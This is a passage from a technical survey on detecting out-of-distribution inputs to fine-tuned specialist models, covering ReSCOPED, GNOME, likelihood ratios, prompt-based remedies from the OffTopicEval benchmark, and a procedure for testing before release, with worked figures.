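ReSCOPED, which Barkley and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a small diffusion model. That model learns to remove noise from the features of ID inputs. In doing so, it learns the slope $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, which points from a feature vector $z$ towards places where ID features are more common. ReSCOPED compares the size of the slope with how fast it changes nearby:

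$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

If the features followed a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the slope would be $-z$ and the denominator $d$, so $T$ would be $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. With 2,560 dimensions, nearly all ID inputs would have a feature vector of length close to 50.6 and a $T$ close to 1. An input whose feature vector was twice as long would have a $T$ of 4. An input at the centre would have a $T$ of 0, so ReSCOPED would flag it as unusual, although it would be the most familiar input possible by both likelihood and Mahalanobis distance. In so many dimensions, almost no real input lies near the centre.

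Real features don't follow a standard normal distribution, and their usual value of $T$ may not be 1. ReSCOPED therefore records $T$ for in-distribution inputs and scores a new input by how common its $T$ is among those values.

The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics card. With Qwen3-4B, the check adds about 5.4 milliseconds between processing the prompt and starting the answer. But Barkley and colleagues used the same frozen model for both the check and the answer. If a fine-tuned specialist generates the answer, the base model also has to process the prompt, and the 5.4 milliseconds don't include that step. A LoRA specialist can share the base model's stored weights, which saves memory, but the base model still has to process the prompt separately.

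ReSCOPED's added complexity may not be necessary. With the largest models tested, a plain Mahalanobis distance was within about half a point of ReSCOPED's AUROC on near-OOD images and on unknown requests in CLINC. With the smallest DINOv3, it beat ReSCOPED by 9 points on near-OOD images.

#### Inputs that look almost familiar

Checks on frozen features are weakest on near-OOD inputs. Stronger features help a lot. On ImageNet-200, AUROC rose from 70.7% with the small version of DINOv3 to 88.7% with the large one. If the scores of ID and OOD images both followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept about 81% of near-OOD images with the small model and 47% with the large one (FPR95). By the same calculation, Qwen3-4B's AUROC of 90.3% on CLINC would mean accepting about 42% of the unknown requests.

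For text, part of the weakness may come from averaging features across all the tokens in a request, as Barkley and colleagues did. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates how an average can hide a difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, a text with two tokens whose feature values are +1 and −1 has the same average as a text with two tokens at 0. *AP-OOD* uses information from the individual tokens instead, and reports better detection for models that summarise or translate.

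A check that uses only the base model also gives up the usual benefit of fine-tuning for new classes from a familiar source.

### Combining both sets of features

Chen and colleagues proposed a score called GNOME that uses the base model's features and the specialist's together. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each, $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$, and puts the two on a common scale before averaging them:

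$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{D_{\text{base}}(x)-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}} + \frac{D_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from ID examples held back from training. Suppose a long film review is 6 standard deviations further than usual from the short reviews in the base model, but only 0.2 in the specialist. Its GNOME score is the negative of the average, −3.1. A request of an unknown type might be 0.5 standard deviations further than usual in the base model and 4 in the specialist, for a score of −2.25. A threshold of −1.5 would reject both, although each is close to the usual distance in one of the two models.

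The table gives the average FPR95 for RoBERTa-base.

| Unfamiliar text | Base features (%) | Specialist's features (%) | GNOME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background shift | 29.90 | 80.95 | 36.88 |
| Semantic shift | 70.68 | 33.89 | 36.10 |
| Text from other tasks | 17.90 | 32.29 | 13.02 |

GNOME came close to the better of the two models on background and semantic shift and beat both on text from other tasks, so an engineer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect loses little by using it. These averages imply that, in a mixture of background and semantic shifts, GNOME would accept the fewest foreign inputs if between about 5% and 83% of them were background shifts. It also did better on both shifts than the contrastive loss with a margin, which requires retraining.

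Removing the scaling raised FPR95 to 44.00% under background shift but lowered it to 33.32% under semantic shift. Averaging the scores of two separately fine-tuned specialists left FPR95 under background shift at 81.35%, so the gain doesn't come merely from running two models.

GNOME can't supply information that both models lack. When the Jigsaw specialist received tweets, GNOME's FPR95 was still 85.88%, worse than the 73.65% obtained from the base model's features alone.

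### Comparing likelihoods

The likelihood ratio of Zhang and colleagues also needs both models. Written in logarithms, and turned round so that a high value marks a familiar text, it is

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{specialist}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Likelihood alone favours short texts, as the newsgroup example showed, but it can mislead even when the lengths are equal, because some texts are easy to predict whatever the model's speciality. Suppose that a language model fine-tuned on contracts receives two texts of 20 tokens each:

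| Text | Log-probability, specialist | Log-probability, base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | −60 | −75 | +15 |
| Nursery rhyme | −20 | −19 | −1 |

The nursery rhyme looks far more familiar than the clause if we use only the specialist's likelihood. Subtracting the base model's log-probability from the specialist's removes the general predictability of each text, so the clause correctly scores higher than the rhyme.

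The likelihood ratio works less well on text that is also unlikely under the base model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary text messages and tested it on spam. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 96.0%, against 86.6% for the ratio. They suggest that deliberate misspellings explain the difference, since the method assumes that out-of-domain inputs are still natural language. On the Enron emails, the ratio did much better than likelihood alone, with an AUROC of 99.1% against 72.1%.

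#### Questions put to specialised models

Short questions contain little text for calculating the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated it on the specialist's answer, on the question and answer together, and on the answer conditional on the question. They tested MetaMath and two other 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one specialised in law and the other in medicine. The foreign questions included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, and PIQA, which concerns everyday physical tasks. The table shows AUROC, with MetaMath's ID questions taken from MATH, a set of competition problems.

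| Specialist | Foreign questions | Question (%) | Answer (%) | Both (%) | Answer given question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | BoolQ | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics | PIQA | 96.8 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Law | BoolQ | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Law | PIQA | 92.4 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 0.5 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 92.7 | 80.1 | 90.7 | 35.2 |
| Medicine | PIQA | 100.0 | 86.1 | 99.9 | 24.7 |

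The answer ratio is the only one above chance in every row, so it is the safest choice for a new specialist model. It is the best ratio only for the law model, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the others. The ratio that works best for mathematics ranks almost every pair the wrong way round for law. An engineer without example questions from outside the model's domain could not tell which ratio works best for it.

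The specialist must also write a full answer before the system can calculate the answer ratio and reject the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system could send rejected questions to the base model instead of refusing to answer them.

No other group appears to have replicated the tests on specialised models. In 2022, Jin and colleagues found that the ratio performed worse than their own contrastive method, but they used GPT-2, a much smaller model than Llama 2 7B. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, the ratio beat the contrastive method on all three sets of near-OOD requests they tried, though only by 91.7% to 90.2% on CLINC.

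### Adding to the prompt

The simplest remedy for a language model is to add a reminder to the prompt. Lei and colleagues, whose OffTopicEval benchmark restricts general models to one job, tested two instructions, adding one or the other after each user message. P-ground tells the model to forget the text above, focus on its system prompt and then respond. Q-ground tells it to rewrite the user's request in its shortest form and respond to that, which should remove any wording that disguises the request.

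The table shows the English-language results for valid requests and for off-topic questions disguised as relevant ones.

| Model | Valid accepted: no addition (%) | Q-ground (%) | P-ground (%) | Disguised refused: no addition (%) | Q-ground (%) | P-ground (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 | 91.43 | 98.29 | 4.21 | 37.09 | 85.43 |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.57 | 88.57 | 86.19 | 23.95 | 73.26 | 96.80 |
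| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 76.26 | 79.65 | 76.44 | 89.36 | 99.27 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.14 | 90.76 | 84.38 | 27.75 | 75.10 | 80.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 | 92.66 | 37.14 | 18.21 | 19.46 | 69.30 |

P-ground made Llama much better at distinguishing valid requests from disguised ones, raising $d'$ from 0.9 to 3.2. It mostly made Gemma refuse more requests of both kinds. Gemma refused far more disguised requests, but also nearly two-thirds of the valid ones, and its $d'$ rose only from −0.3 to 0.2. Q-ground lowered Gemma's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 94.22% to 63.79%.

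The effect also varied with language. The P-ground instruction raised Mistral's acceptance of valid requests in English, so testing only in English would not have revealed that it cut acceptance from 75.43% to 30.48% in Chinese and from 66.57% to 18.57% in Hindi.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a vector to the model's activations to make it follow its instructions more closely. With the vector, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model that schedules medical appointments refused 39% of disguised questions, up from 0%, but accepted 65% of valid requests, down from 77%. The best layer and strength for the vector differed between models and jobs, so each combination needs its own search.

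All these results come from prompting general models. A specialist model that narrow fine-tuning has trained to answer everything might be less responsive to such a reminder, and Lei and colleagues did not test one.

### A test before release

Since each remedy can help with one kind of input and harm another, the engineer has to measure its effect on the system in question. Bui and colleagues compared each detector with its own base model, which offers a good pattern for a release test:

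1. Collect ID inputs and three sets of unfamiliar ones: near-OOD, far-OOD and background shift. For the factory, these could be photographs of rust stains, of gloves and of familiar faults under a different camera.
2. Decide in advance whether the system should reject the background-shift inputs or label them.
3. Score every set with the base model and the specialist, using the same score and the same ID examples to fit it. For language models, use the same prompt and questions.
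4. Report the AUROC for each set, to measure separability.
5. Report separately how many inputs of each set the complete system rejects at the threshold it will use, including ID inputs.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the model, the prompt or the threshold.

Measuring separability and rejection separately helps the engineer choose a remedy. If AUROC is unchanged but the system rejects fewer gloves, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has fallen for the specialist but not for the base model, a check on the base model's features or a combined score is more promising. For an object detector, the engineer should also measure coverage, because neither figure counts objects that the detector fails to box.

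Test sets need to be large enough to support the claim. If the system rejects all 300 gloves in a test, it could still accept about 1% of such gloves in use. Chat systems also need tests with more than one message. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 68.92% of disguised off-topic questions when they came first, but only 2.79% after it had answered one.

#### Choosing the threshold

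A threshold chosen using one set of unfamiliar test inputs can fail on another. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold on MetaMath's answer ratio to catch 95% of the PIQA questions. Based on Zhang and colleagues' results, this would also reject about 11% of valid mathematics problems, which might be acceptable. Catching 95% of the BoolQ questions, however, would mean rejecting about 86% of the mathematics problems. The PIQA threshold must therefore miss a much larger share of the BoolQ questions than of the PIQA questions. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, it would catch only about a fifth of the BoolQ questions.

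Setting a threshold on ID inputs lets the engineer choose what share of valid inputs to reject, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the system will catch. The engineer still needs the three unfamiliar sets to measure that. Using those sets to choose between scores creates the same problem as using them to tune the threshold. The final figures should therefore come from unfamiliar inputs used for neither purpose, preferably from different sources.
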